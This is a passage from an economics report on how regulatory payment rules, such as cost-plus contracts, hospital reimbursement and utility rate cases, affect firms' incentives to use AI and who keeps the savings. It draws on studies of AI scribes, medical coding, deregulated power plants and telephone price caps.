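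Supporters of the exemptions reply that requiring companies to disclose their costs keeps new ones out of military work. Congress wanted to remove barriers to entry and attract more suppliers, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars' *2026 NDAA Potentially Historic Changes for NDCs* (2026). A software company that sells mostly to private customers may not keep its accounts the way the government requires, and may decide one contract isn't worth the trouble. If the rules drive away a second bidder, the agency could lose more than it gains from seeing the first bidder's costs.

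Toh and Gledhill answer that companies track most of these costs anyway and can charge the government for compliance work. They also cite a 2022 finding by congressional auditors that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts did not require certified data even then. Disclosure requirements therefore can't explain why companies stayed away from most contracts, although they could still deter a company that hopes to win a large one.

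Cost data are also harder to interpret for AI than for aircraft parts. In the Army example, the supplier appears to earn $30 million a year above its running costs. But it may have spent $1 billion developing the model, which it also sells to many other customers. If it assigns $30 million a year of that spending to the Army, it earns nothing on the contract. Certified accounts would not determine how much the Army ought to pay toward development, but they would show that running costs fell from $20 million to $10 million. The Army could most reasonably ask to share that saving.

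The Pentagon can still demand cost data from an exempt company, but a senior purchasing official has to justify the request and notify Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, expects such requests to be rare. The case for one is strongest when the Army renews a large AI contract with a single supplier, because there are no rival bids to show whether the work has become cheaper.

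## Using AI to raise billed amounts and permitted prices

AI can also help a company charge more. Contractors, utilities and hospitals earn their income partly through documents such as cost reports, rate filings and medical bills, which language models are good at preparing.

A company that charges cost plus 10% loses $1 million of profit when AI cuts its costs by $10 million. If AI instead finds $10 million of allowable costs that the company had forgotten to claim, profit rises by $11 million, because the company was already paying those costs. Hospitals and doctors mostly charge a price per service, so they keep any labor savings until insurers negotiate lower prices. But they lose a fee when AI makes a visit or scan unnecessary, and they gain when AI supports a higher bill for a visit that would happen anyway.

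### How a fuller note raises the bill

US doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels, depending on how complicated their decisions were or how long the visit took. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* uses $10 to $40 as the typical price difference between codes.

An AI scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. Suppose a doctor renews a patient's blood pressure pills and also checks on their diabetes. A hurried note that mentions only the blood pressure may support billing the visit at level 3. The scribe records both conditions, which may support level 4, although the doctor did the same work. If a hospital group handles 2.5 million visits a year and scribes move one in ten up to a level that pays $40 more, it collects an extra $10 million.

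Insurers usually pay a set amount for a hospital stay, based on the patient's diagnosis. A second diagnosis, such as anemia after a birth, can move the stay into a higher-paying tier. Some AI tools search the whole medical record for diagnoses like this that the hospital could add to the bill.

### What PwC measured

PwC's *Medical cost trend* projects a 9% rise in employers' medical costs for 2027, based on an April and May 2026 survey of actuaries at 27 insurers, with answers weighted by membership. The insurers cover more than 103 million people in employer plans and 8 million with individual policies. Nearly 70% of the participants put AI-assisted documentation among the top three causes of rising costs, and about 20% put it first.

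PwC ranked the causes by how far each might push costs above their historical trend, so the top-ranked cause may not be the largest. *AI was supposed to cut health care costs* (Kim, 2026) reports that one of the PwC report's authors said labor and supplies still account for more of the increase. The actuaries work for the companies that pay the bills, which have an interest in blaming hospitals. But insurers use such forecasts to set premiums, so a careless one would cost them money.

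### What billing records show

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco with 867 who did not. They measured billing in relative value units, the points that Medicare uses to price services. After adoption, doctors with scribes billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week than the trend among the other doctors would predict. The weekly gain is worth about $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare prices.

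Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week, which UCSF says is a 2.8% increase. That implies a baseline of about 29 visits a week, so higher billing per visit accounts for very roughly two-thirds of the gain. A hospital group would need about 3,300 such doctors to collect an extra $10 million a year. Holmgren said in Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* that the numbers are modest because large health systems don't make their money from office visits.

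*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) found a much larger effect at another hospital network. Doctors there billed about 20% more work per month once they had access to an AI scribe. They saw five or six more patients a month and billed about three more visits at levels 4 and 5. The network gave doctors access in stages without telling them the date in advance, so they are less likely to have changed their habits beforehand. The UCSF doctors chose whether to use the tool, and the most eager users may have differed from the rest.

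*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes claims that Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers received from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where the share of stays billed as complex grew fastest, that share rose from 46.8% to 59.8%. At the other hospitals, it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%. Some difference in growth was inevitable because the researchers selected the first group for its fast growth.

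Wennberg and colleagues have stronger evidence from childbirth. In hospitals where diagnoses of anemia after birth grew by more than 30%, the share of maternity stays with that diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. They estimate that this one code added $22 million to spending. They also attribute about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to heavier coding. According to HFMA, the association of hospital finance managers, the same research group blames hospitals' AI-assisted coding for $2.3 billion of extra spending over three years, at least $1.67 billion of it on outpatient care.

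The evidence linking AI to heavier coding is weak. Wennberg and colleagues infer the link from timing, since coding rose as hospitals were adopting the tools, but federal inspectors had already found a similar rise in Medicare billing from 2014 to 2019. Trilliant Health tracked six health systems that announced AI scribes and found that the share of follow-up visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points from 2018 to 2024. But the analysis had no comparison group, new coding rules took effect in 2021, and scribes spread mostly late in the period. Researchers at the University of Minnesota plan to use Medicare claims to separate the effect of extra visits from that of heavier coding.

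Sellers make bolder claims. One scribe company advertises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician, more than four times what Holmgren and colleagues measured.

### Whether the old notes were too thin

Doctors and hospitals reply that the old bills were too low. Busy clinicians leave out long-standing conditions and understate how hard a decision was, according to Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*. Trilliant Health adds that some doctors may have billed low for fear of fraud charges. Aslim and colleagues believe that billing for complex visits grew at their network because a scribe records more of the care doctors actually deliver. They may well be right, but a scribe that overstated the care would produce the same billing figures.

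The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to older and sicker patients and to simple cases moving out of hospitals. It cites a roughly 5% rise from 2019 to 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick patients are. But hospitals' diagnosis codes determine that index, so heavier coding would raise it too.

The childbirth data partly support both explanations. The hospitals with fast growth started at 4.0%, well below the 7.9% at other hospitals, which suggests that they had been missing cases. They then rose far above the others, which reached only 8.2%. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with extreme growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. That figure probably overstates the problem elsewhere, because the system was an outlier and the insurer was paying the bills.

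AI scribes could make such disputes easier to settle because they record the visit. Trilliant Health suggests that auditors compare the recording with the bill. At the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, though, recordings are kept for only 30 days.

Accurate codes can still raise the price of unchanged care. Suppose a clinic bills half its visits at $100 and half at $140, an average of $120. It adopts an AI scribe, bills 60% at the higher level and collects an average of $124. If the insurer negotiated its prices when notes were less complete, those prices may already have been higher to make up for missing codes. The insurer can bring the average back to $120 by cutting every price by about 3%. A clinic without a scribe that still bills half its visits at each level would then collect about $116 per visit for the same work. Dai and colleagues warn of this result for late adopters,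 many of them small practices and clinics for the poor.

### How higher bills enlarge an insurer's margin

When an insurer spends only the required minimum of 80% of premiums on claims, each extra $10 million of claims lets it collect another $2.5 million for overhead and profit. It may therefore have little reason to resist heavier coding once it has raised premiums to match, and its customers pay for both the higher bills and the larger margin.

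Insurers that spend more than the required minimum share of premiums on care still have good reason to resist higher bills, since the added cost first comes out of their own profit. So do insurers that run self-funded plans, where the employer pays the bills.

### Automated review and the contest over claims

In October 2025, the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level, according to Dai and colleagues. The UCSF study ended in April 2025, so its finding that scribes did not lead to more denials is weak evidence of how insurers have responded since.

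The AHA objects that some insurers cut payments without reading the medical record, and that they often reverse the decision when the hospital appeals. It also accuses insurers of wanting their members to look sick when government payments to the insurer depend on members' health risk, but healthy when a hospital bills the insurer. PwC advises insurers to check expensive claims before paying them, and to use AI to sort claims and gather evidence but not to make the decision.

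A simple model shows what can happen when AI makes paperwork cheaper for both sides. A hospital and an insurer disagree about V dollars. The hospital files pages of argument that cost it c each, and the insurer files pages that cost it k each. Suppose the hospital's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages. If each side files the number of pages that is best for it given what the other files, then

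hospital's chance of winning = k / (c + k)

each side's spending = V × c × k / (c + k)²

| Cost of a page, for a $100 dispute | Hospital's chance | Each side spends | Pages filed (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for both sides | 50% | $25 | 100 |
| Halves for both | 50% | $25 | 200 |
| Halves for the hospital only | 67% | $22 | 133 |
| Halves for the hospital, falls by three-quarters for the insurer | 33% | $22 | 267 |

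When the cost halves for both sides, they file twice as many pages and the result is the same. The result changes only if one side gains an advantage over the other. The AEI commentator likewise expects the net effect on health costs to depend on which side uses AI better.

Cheaper paperwork also makes small disputes worth contesting. With equal costs, each side expects to win half of the disputed money and spends a quarter of it on argument, leaving it a quarter ahead. If opening a dispute costs each side $25, only amounts above $100 are worth contesting. If AI cuts that cost to $5, the threshold falls to $20, and a $40 cut from level 4 to level 3 becomes worth contesting. The hospital and the insurer then each spend $15, with $5 going to open the dispute and $10 to argument, and each gets $20 on average. They could have agreed on the same split for free, but a side that stopped contesting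 would lose the whole $40, so neither wants to stop first.

The model treats good and bad claims alike. If AI makes evidence easier to assemble, and the people deciding appeals read it, a hospital with a valid claim that could not afford to appeal before would gain. The contest is most wasteful where the arguments have little to do with the care provided.

PwC reports that doctors and insurers filed 2.6 million arbitration cases over out-of-network bills in 2025, and that doctors and hospitals won 88% of them. The model would produce that result only if a page cost insurers about seven times as much as it cost doctors and hospitals. The arbitration rules, or a habit of filing only strong cases, are more likely to explain it, and PwC blames the process rather than AI.

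*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, applies its framework to medical billing in an appendix. It predicts that hospitals' AI will push bills up together, insurers' AI will learn to deny more, and overhead will grow. Testing either side's software alone would miss the problem. The appendix argues by analogy and does not use billing data.

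Customers also bear the costs of the contest. Hospitals pay for their appeals departments out of what they receive from insurers, and insurers pay for their reviewers out of premiums. Pearson (2026) argues in *AI Has the Potential to Lower Healthcare Spending. Will it?* that patients will see savings only if insurers insist on lower prices when AI makes care cheaper to deliver.

### AI in utility rate cases

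A utility can use AI in the same way when it asks its regulator for higher prices. If its shareholders have $5 billion in the rate base, raising the authorized return on equity by 0.2 percentage points brings in $10 million a year. Until the next reset, this is worth as much as a tool that saves $10 million a year on operating costs, and the utility doesn't have to retrain any crews.

Basrai, in *How GenAI could simplify rate case filings amid energy transition movement*, describes a tool that the consulting firm EY is selling for this purpose. It searches past cases for precedents, adapts old answers to regulators' questions and looks for patterns in past decisions, so that a utility can shape its request to what the regulator tends to accept. Basrai argues that demand is high because US utilities asked for a record $18.13 billion of increases in 2023 and a case can take 12 to 18 months.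 These claims come from the seller, and Basrai reports no case in which the tool changed a decision or measurably cut the cost of filing. Basrai also calls the technology a prototype in one article and "already in pilot applications" in another.

Basrai also suggests that customers could benefit from fairer prices and from money the utility saves on the filing. The savings would help them a little, but a utility that can predict what its regulator will approve has no obvious reason to ask for less.

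Suppose a utility and the state's consumer advocate disagree about $60 million a year, and each would normally win half. In the contest model, if AI halves the cost of argument for the utility alone, the utility's expected share rises from $30 million to $40 million. Customers pay the extra $10 million a year until the next review.

Basrai does not discuss whether regulators and consumer advocates have similar tools. Even if they do, the utility has an advantage because it holds the cost records. But past filings and decisions are mostly public, so an advocate's office could search them cheaply with a general-purpose model. It could also use AI to compare a utility's request with those of neighboring utilities, or to draft many more questions about each cost. AI might even matter more to the advocate than to the utility, because an advocate with a fixed budget cannot spend more when more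 money is at stake. Halving the cost of each argument lets it make twice as many.

More arguments from both sides would give the regulator more to read before the same deadline, and many agencies are already short of staff. Because New York requires utilities to report every use of AI, its regulator should at least know whether AI helped write the request.

### When doctors support AI and when they oppose it

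Doctors also influence which uses of AI Medicare and private insurers will pay for. Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, model this influence using cases such as chest X-rays, for which a radiologist bills a fee to read the image and write a report. The gain to the organized group of doctors from using AI on one case is

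gain = B − θx

B is the saving the group keeps, θ is its profit on a paid report, and x is the share of reports that AI replaces.

Suppose the group earns $50 in profit on each report, and AI that prepares images and takes measurements saves it $25 per report. While AI only assists, the group gains that $25. If AI writes the report alone and the group still runs the AI service, the group keeps the $25 saving but loses the $50 profit, leaving it $25 worse off than without AI. AI can usually help with a report before it can replace one, so the group first supports better AI and later opposes it. This happens whenever the profit on the reports it will lose exceeds the total saving.

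In the model, the insurer or public agency that pays for care weighs the group's gain against the value to patients. At first it covers more AI than patients would choose. Fooken and colleagues mention software that helps radiologists read mammograms. Its use spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, although large studies found no gain in accuracy. Later the payer covers too little AI, and the shortfall grows as AI improves.

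If the same agency also decides how often a doctor must sign a report, it can keep the group's support by requiring extra paid reports. In the paper's numerical example, it requires about one unnecessary report for every six cases. This delays the group's opposition, but patients pay for the extra reports through premiums and taxes.

Who keeps the return when AI works alone makes a large difference. The group might own the AI service, or the money might go to a hospital or another company. Converting the example's capability scale into the share of reports that AI can replace gives these turning points:

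| Who keeps the saving when AI works alone | Too little AI use begins when AI can replace (independent body sets the report rule) | Same, when one agency sets both rules |
|---|---|---|
| The organized doctors | 38% of reports | 51% of reports |
| Someone else | 18% of reports | 38% of reports |

Doctors who don't receive the savings from AI lose the full $50 on each report it replaces, so they turn against it much earlier. Ownership has been shifting from doctors to hospital systems. At least 47% of US doctors worked for or with hospital systems in 2024, up from less than 30% in 2012, according to government figures cited by PwC. The employer may then collect the savings while doctors' societies still comment on the rules.

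AI scribes fit the stage at which doctors support AI, because they save time without replacing the paid visit. Nearly all the doctors in the network Aslim and colleagues studied had used one within 14 months. The model assumes fixed fees and leaves out billing visits at higher-paying codes, which would presumably make doctors support AI even more.

Fooken and colleagues have not tested the model on data and do not claim to know anyone's motives. In 2020, US radiology societies supported AI that assists radiologists and opposed AI that reads scans without them, as the model would predict. But the societies argued that performance was uncertain and could vary between sites, which is a sensible reason for caution whether or not fees are involved.

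Comparing payment systems could help distinguish these explanations. Salaried radiologists, such as those in Danish hospitals, lose no fee when AI reads a normal X-ray, so opposition from them would suggest concerns about safety. Where providers receive a fixed sum per case, each report takes time but earns nothing extra, so the model predicts that providers will use their influence to push for fewer reports than patients need.

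## Evidence from earlier technologies and changes of rule

When a government changes how it pays an industry, researchers can compare the firms the new rule affects most with those it barely affects. Economists have done this for US hospitals, power plants and telephone companies. Their studies predate generative AI, but they show what firms did about staff, suppliers and new equipment once others stopped covering their costs.

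### Medicare's 1983 payment rule for hospitals

Medicare used to repay hospitals for its share of their costs. In the average hospital, Medicare patients accounted for 38% of patient days in 1983, so the program covered roughly 38% of the cost of inpatient care. In October 1983 it began paying a fixed amount for each patient, based on the diagnosis, but this covered only operating costs, such as wages and supplies. Medicare went on repaying its share of depreciation and interest for another eight years, then phased out these repayments by 2001.

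The change made labor more expensive for hospitals relative to equipment. Suppose Medicare covers 38% of a hospital's costs, other payers pay fixed prices, and a tool would cut labor costs by $10 million a year. Under the old rule, the hospital keeps 62% of that saving and bears 62% of the tool's cost. Under the new rule, it keeps the whole $10 million and still bears only 62% of the tool's cost if the tool counts as capital.

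| Hospital's yearly gain ($m) | Old rule | New rule, tool counts as capital | New rule, tool counts as an operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool costs $8m a year | 1.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Tool costs $12m a year | −1.2 | 2.6 | −2.0 |

In the second row, the hospital gains from buying a tool that costs $2 million a year more than it saves, because Medicare pays $4.6 million of the cost.

Acemoglu and Finkelstein (2008), in *Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries*, tested whether hospitals responded to this incentive. Using data on about 6,200 hospitals a year from 1980 to 1986, they compared hospitals with many Medicare patients to those with few or none. They measured capital by depreciation, which averaged 4.5% of operating costs, and counted the services and technologies each hospital offered, from blood banks to CT scanners.

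| Outcome | Effect of the new rule on a hospital with the average Medicare share |
|---|---|
| Depreciation relative to operating costs | About 10% higher over the first three years |
| Operating costs, mostly wages | About 7% lower by the third year |
| Depreciation in dollars | No clear change |
| Services and technologies offered | About one more, on an average of 25 |
| Length of a patient's stay | About 3% shorter by the third year |

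Hospitals cut labor and kept total capital spending about level, but changed what they bought. Acemoglu and Finkelstein think hospitals probably spent less on buildings. More intensive treatment at the start of a stay may have replaced some days of nursing. Many experts had expected the reform to slow the spread of expensive technology because they overlooked that Medicare was still reimbursing hospitals for capital costs.

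Seven of the ten advanced technologies studied spread faster in hospitals with more Medicare patients. Only three (CT scanners, open-heart surgery and neonatal intensive care) pass a stricter test that accounts for the greater chance of a false positive when ten technologies are tested. The neonatal result is puzzling because Medicare mainly covers older people. One explanation is that hospitals had some freedom to assign unrelated equipment costs to Medicare.

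Hospitals with different Medicare shares followed broadly similar trends before 1983, which supports the comparison. But much of the effect on the ratio of capital to labor comes from comparing ordinary hospitals with exempt ones, such as psychiatric and children's hospitals. When Acemoglu and Finkelstein compare only hospitals of the same type, that effect shrinks to a third and is only marginally significant. The estimated increase in the number of technologies hardly changes, so that result is more robust.

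The study does not measure who received the saving. Acemoglu and Finkelstein cite reviews that link the reform to lower hospital spending and lower hospital profit margins, without substantial harm to patients' health. Medicare, and therefore taxpayers, probably received much of the saving because the fixed payments were low.

The 1983 reform is the closest precedent for labor-saving AI. It increased hospitals' reward for saving labor without changing how they were paid for equipment, and hospitals could then buy new technology that replaced some staff time. A utility between rate cases is in a similar position, since it keeps what it saves on wages and can later earn a return on the equipment that produced the savings.

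### Power plants released from cost-based prices

Until the mid-1990s, most US power plants belonged to utilities whose regulators set prices from costs. Many states then restructured the industry. Utilities sold their plants or moved them into unregulated companies, and the new owners had to compete in wholesale markets and could keep what they saved. California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 stopped restructuring partway, so economists could compare the restructured plants with similar ones still under the old rules.

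Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram (2007), in *Do Markets Reduce Costs?*, studied 647 power plants from 1981 to 1999. For the same output, investor-owned plants in restructuring states cut staff by about 3% and non-fuel spending by about 5% relative to investor-owned plants in other states. The reductions were about 6% and 12% relative to plants owned by governments and cooperatives, which restructuring hardly affected. The second comparison may be better if utilities in other states cut costs because they feared their own state would restructure next. But government plants tend to differ from investor-owned plants in size and age, so the true effect could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

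The savings began after a state's first formal hearings, before most plants faced any competition. They came almost entirely from plants that had previously used more staff and money than similar plants, and those plants cut both by about 10%. Fabrizio and colleagues found no measurable gain in fuel efficiency, though they could easily have missed an improvement of 1% in their data.

Milder reforms that kept the regulated monopoly in place seem to have done less. Fabrizio and colleagues cite an earlier study by Knittel, which found that incentive plans targeting a plant's performance or fuel costs raised efficiency by 1% to 2%, while price caps and rate freezes usually had no clear effect or a negative one. A longer wait between rate cases may therefore not be enough, on its own, to make a utility look harder for AI savings.

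Fuel costs much more than staff, making up about 80% of a power plant's variable costs, and regulators commonly let utilities pass this cost directly to customers. Cicala (2014), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, compared 87 coal plants that left cost-based regulation with nearby regulated plants that burned the same type of coal. The price the deregulated plants paid for coal fell by about 12% relative to the regulated plants, saving about $1 billion a year. Most of the drop took about three years to appear, perhaps because old contracts had to expire first.

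Some of that money might have moved from mines to power companies. But the deregulated plants also switched to mines with thicker seams closer to the surface, which needed about 25% less labor to dig the same amount of coal. So part of the saving was a real reduction in the work needed to produce electricity.

The same change of rule did not change the price plants paid for natural gas, even though the same utilities often owned both coal and gas plants. Gas is a uniform product with public prices, so a regulator can see whether a utility is overpaying. Coal varies from mine to mine, and utilities buy it through confidential contracts. Cicala concludes that cost-based regulation does the most damage where the regulator knows least about what the firm could have paid.

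Owners of deregulated plants also avoided capital spending that owners of regulated plants accepted. Power plants could meet new limits on sulfur pollution by burning cleaner coal or by installing scrubbers, expensive machines that clean the exhaust. Only 3 of roughly 200 deregulated generating units installed a scrubber in the first six years. Regulated units, whose owners could add a scrubber to the rate base, installed them about twice as often over the whole period.

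### A dispute over seven Illinois plants

Han, Houde and colleagues (2021) dispute the 12% figure for coal in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, a comment with the same main title as the original paper. They repeated the analysis with methods that limit the influence of extreme cases and estimated price cuts of 3% to 5%, none statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference comes from seven plants that belonged to one utility, Commonwealth Edison in Illinois. It had paid several times more for coal than any other utility in the data, and about two-thirds of its price cut came before it gave up the plants. Han and colleagues trace the cut largely to a contract that the company renegotiated in 1992, years before Illinois held its first hearing on deregulation.

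Cicala (2021) replied that these plants were locked into expensive long-term contracts and got market prices only after deregulation. In his reanalysis, both coal and gas plants cut the price they paid for fuel by about as much as they had been overpaying relative to their neighbors. He argues that excluding the firms with the most to gain is a poor way to estimate the effect of deregulation.

Han and colleagues offer the better guide to a typical plant, which seems to have gained little. The total savings depend heavily on the plants that were overpaying, and on whether Commonwealth Edison's costs would have kept falling under the old rules. If the average effect was only 3% to 5%, deregulation saved perhaps $250 million to $400 million a year on coal instead of $1 billion. Fabrizio and colleagues found that high-cost plants made nearly all the staff cuts, which fits both accounts. If AI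 follows the same pattern, a change of rule would matter most for the companies that now run their offices least efficiently.

### Who kept the power plants' savings

Fabrizio et al. and Cicala measure costs, not customers' bills. In most of the new wholesale markets, the last plant needed to meet demand sets the price paid to every plant. If a coal plant cuts its cost from $30 to $27 per megawatt-hour while a gas plant sets the price at $40, the coal plant's owner earns $3 more per megawatt-hour and customers still pay $40. Under the old rules, customers would have received the $3 through the automatic fuel adjustment, but the utility would have had little reason to find the saving.

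In *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, MacKay and Mercadal (2022) used detailed records of electricity sales to study how deregulation affected costs and markups. Costs fell modestly, but markups rose by more, so consumers paid higher prices. MacKay and Mercadal attribute this mainly to the market power of wholesale electricity sellers.

Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?* gives reasons to doubt that they have, including economist Jim Bushnell's observation that, excluding California, prices in restructured states have not risen very differently from those in states that kept traditional utilities. But even if that is right, customers have gained little from the lower costs. Ending cost-based pricing can therefore lead a company to cut costs without passing the savings on to customers, and the same could happen with AI.

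### Telephone companies and digital equipment

A price cap limits what a company may charge for several years, whatever its costs turn out to be. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, many states moved their local telephone companies from a limit on the return on capital to price caps or other incentive plans, while other states kept the old rule. The companies were then installing fiber-optic cable and digital equipment, so researchers could compare how fast they modernized under each rule.

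Greenstein, McMaster and Spiller (1995), in *The Effect of Incentive Regulation on Infrastructure Modernization*, studied investment by all the large local phone companies after the breakup of the Bell System. According to Spiller's later summary of the research to that point, in a grant description, companies under price regulation installed more digital equipment than companies with a limited return on capital. Price regulation also led to more digital equipment than plans that made companies share high earnings with customers.

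*The Impact of State Incentive Regulation on the U.S. Telecommunications Industry* (Ai and Sappington, 2002) covered a longer period, from 1986 to 1999, and also found more modernization under price caps, earnings sharing and moratoria on rate cases than under the old rule. The evidence on costs is weaker. Companies generally had lower costs under a moratorium, but under price caps and earnings sharing they did so only where local competition was strong enough.

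The results on modernization are compatible with the theory of capital bias, which predicts that a company earning a return on capital will want more equipment. Such a company can spend heavily on capital without buying the newest kind, and it may be slow to replace old equipment that still earns a return. Digital equipment can reduce maintenance work and make new services possible, and a company under a price cap keeps the extra profit. A utility might likewise build more than it needs and still be slow to adopt AI.

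It is less clear how much of the gain reached telephone customers. In *Estimating the Welfare Effects of Digital Infrastructure*, Greenstein and Spiller find that demand responded to the companies' digital investment, which suggests that customers valued it but does not show whether their bills fell.

These comparisons are less convincing than the hospital study because states chose their own rules. A state may have offered a price cap to a company that was already modernizing or had promised to do so. The price cap would then appear to have caused equipment purchases that the company was going to make anyway.

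### How far these results apply to AI

In the hospital and power plant studies, staff and other operating costs fell by roughly 3% to 12% when firms had to bear those costs themselves. For a company with $100 million of such costs, that is $3 million to $12 million a year. A company under a cost-based rule can therefore go for years without making a saving about as large as the $10 million tool's, even when the saving requires no new technology. Some of the AI savings that companies report in the next few years may come from removing inefficiency they could have removed earlier.

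Cicala, Lieber and Marone found that insurers let claims rise when a new rule reduced the reward for holding them down. Similarly, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities own more capital when regulators allow them higher returns. Firms respond to the incentives a rule creates, whether the rule is getting stricter or looser.

Companies often rent AI, unlike scanners and scrubbers. Medicare counted equipment leases as capital, so a hospital could lease a scanner and still have Medicare repay part of the cost. A fee for an AI service would more likely have counted as a purchased service, which is an operating cost. If the hospital in the example paid for the $8 million tool this way, the reform would raise the gain from $1.2 million to $2 million, instead of to $5 million. A rule like Medicare's would still encourage hospitals to use rented AI, but much less than it encouraged them to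 buy scanners.

AI also cuts office work more than plant work, which makes its savings harder to check. Power companies published detailed data on the staff and spending at each plant, yet some plants still used far more than others. Regulators have nothing comparable for legal departments or billing offices. On Cicala's reasoning, cost-based regulation should distort purchases of customized AI services sold at privately negotiated prices, as it distorted purchases of coal. It should do less harm to purchases of general-purpose models at published prices, as with gas.

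AI also differs from these earlier cases in pace. The hospitals' response was still growing after three years, and the coal plants took about as long to settle at lower prices. AI tools can improve or become cheaper within months, so a company may choose several times between price reviews. Long contracts could therefore be more costly than they were for coal. Suppose a utility signs up for five years at $4 million a year, and the market price of the same service falls by 30% each year. The utility pays $20 million for a service that would have cost about $11 million if bought one year at a time. If the regulator accepts the contract as prudent, customers may pay most of the extra $9 million.

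Finally, the rules changed in these studies while firms could choose among mostly existing technologies, whereas with AI the technology is changing under mostly unchanged rules. The studies suggest how AI use might differ between companies under different rules, but they help little in predicting how much AI any one company will use.

### AI use and profit margins in 2025 and 2026

In late April 2026, 19.8% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks, and 23.0% expected to do so in the next six months. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures, along with late-March rates of 35.3% for firms with at least 250 employees and 45% for information services, the highest of any broad industry. Most utilities and health insurers are large, so 35% is a better first guess for them than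 20%.

The survey's results are hard to compare over time. Until October 2025 the bureau asked only whether firms used AI to produce goods and services, and 10% said yes. It then widened the question to cover any business function, which captures office work too. Part of the apparent doubling since then comes from the new wording.

Yu and colleagues used a language model to score how deeply S&P 500 companies use AI, from 1 (no use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). The scores were based on passages about AI in the companies' annual reports for 2016 to 2025. In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5, and another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected it to affect their finances. Two-thirds of the companies that scored 5 were technology companies. Only about 4% of the other companies scored 5.

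Profit margins followed a J-shaped curve, lower in the early stages of AI adoption and higher among the companies furthest along. Yu and colleagues found no link between AI use and either capital spending or revenue per employee. They stress that these findings are descriptive and don't show what AI caused, since profitable companies may find AI easier to afford.

The study groups utilities with retailers, drugmakers and carmakers, so it does not show whether AI affects margins differently under a profit cap. Annual reports may also understate what regulated companies do with AI, because a utility that tells investors about large AI savings also tells its regulator. Some companies advertise these savings anyway, as PG&E's presentations show.

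Even with a separate group for capped companies, profit margins could mislead. The same $10 million saving moves the margin in different directions in the examples from earlier sections:

| Company and saving | Profit as a share of revenue, before | After | Change in profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost plus 10% | 9.1% | 9.1% | −1 |
| Fixed fee of $10m | 9.1% | 10.0% | 0 |
| Price frozen until the next review | 9.1% | 18.2% | +10 |
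| Insurer at 80%, saves on administration | 5.0% | 6.0% | +10 |
| Insurer at 80%, saves on claims and lowers premiums | 5.0% | 4.8% | −2.5 |

In the second row, the margin rises because customers pay less, even though the company earns no extra profit. A researcher who saw flat margins at a capped company could not tell whether AI had failed to cut costs or customers had received the savings.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees no sign that AI is raising margins outside the technology sector, according to the AI news site The Decoder. He expects regulated industries such as health care and energy to wait longest for productivity gains, because they must redesign their processes and meet privacy requirements. This is an investor's forecast, and it concerns rules about safety and data, not profit. Both kinds of rule could slow AI adoption in the same company,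 and adoption rates alone would not separate their effects.

The date a company starts using a tool would be better evidence. If profit rules matter, utilities should tend to start using labor-saving tools soon after their prices reset, while privacy rules would slow adoption equally at any point in the pricing cycle. New York's twice-yearly reports on utilities' AI use could eventually allow that comparison, if they include the date each tool came into service.

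## Rules that divide savings between firms and customers

The hospitals and power plants that cut costs after a change of rule had begun to bear more of those costs themselves. A regulator can also choose something between repaying every cost and fixing the price. Suppose it repays a firm's costs and adds

payment = a − b × cost overrun

The cost overrun is the actual cost minus a target, so a saving is a negative overrun. The firm receives a fee, *a*, for meeting the target exactly, and *b* is the share of any saving it keeps and of any overrun it bears. The firm recovers all its costs plus a fixed fee if *b* is 0, and it has a fixed price if *b* is 1.

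Most of the rules covered so far can be placed on this line. For utilities, the table shows the firm's share of the present value of a permanent saving at an 8% discount rate, assuming the firm starts using the tool just after a price reset.

| Rule | b |
|---|---|
| Insurer at its 80% minimum, saving on claims and lowering premiums | −0.25 |
| Cost plus 10% | −0.10 |
| Cost plus a fixed fee | 0 |
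| Five-year price cap, savings shared 50/50 | 0.16 |
| Incentive-fee contract with an 80/20 split, during the contract | 0.20 |
| Utility with three years between price resets | 0.21 |
| Five-year price cap | 0.32 |
| Price that never changes | 1 |

### The profit that strong incentives leave behind

A fixed price gives a firm the most reason to cut costs, but it can be an expensive way to get those savings. Laffont and Tirole built the standard theory of this tradeoff. In their model, the regulator sees a firm's final cost but doesn't know how low the firm's costs were to begin with or how hard it worked to reduce them.

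Suppose a utility's yearly costs are equally likely to be $100 million or $90 million, and the regulator can't tell which. Either way, the utility can install an AI tool that saves $10 million a year, but the management effort and disruption are equivalent to a cost of $4 million a year, which it can't bill to anyone. Reorganizing its departments around the tool would save another $5 million and take another $4 million of unbilled effort. The regulator has to pay enough to keep the higher-cost utility in business, so it sets *a* at the lowest level that does so.

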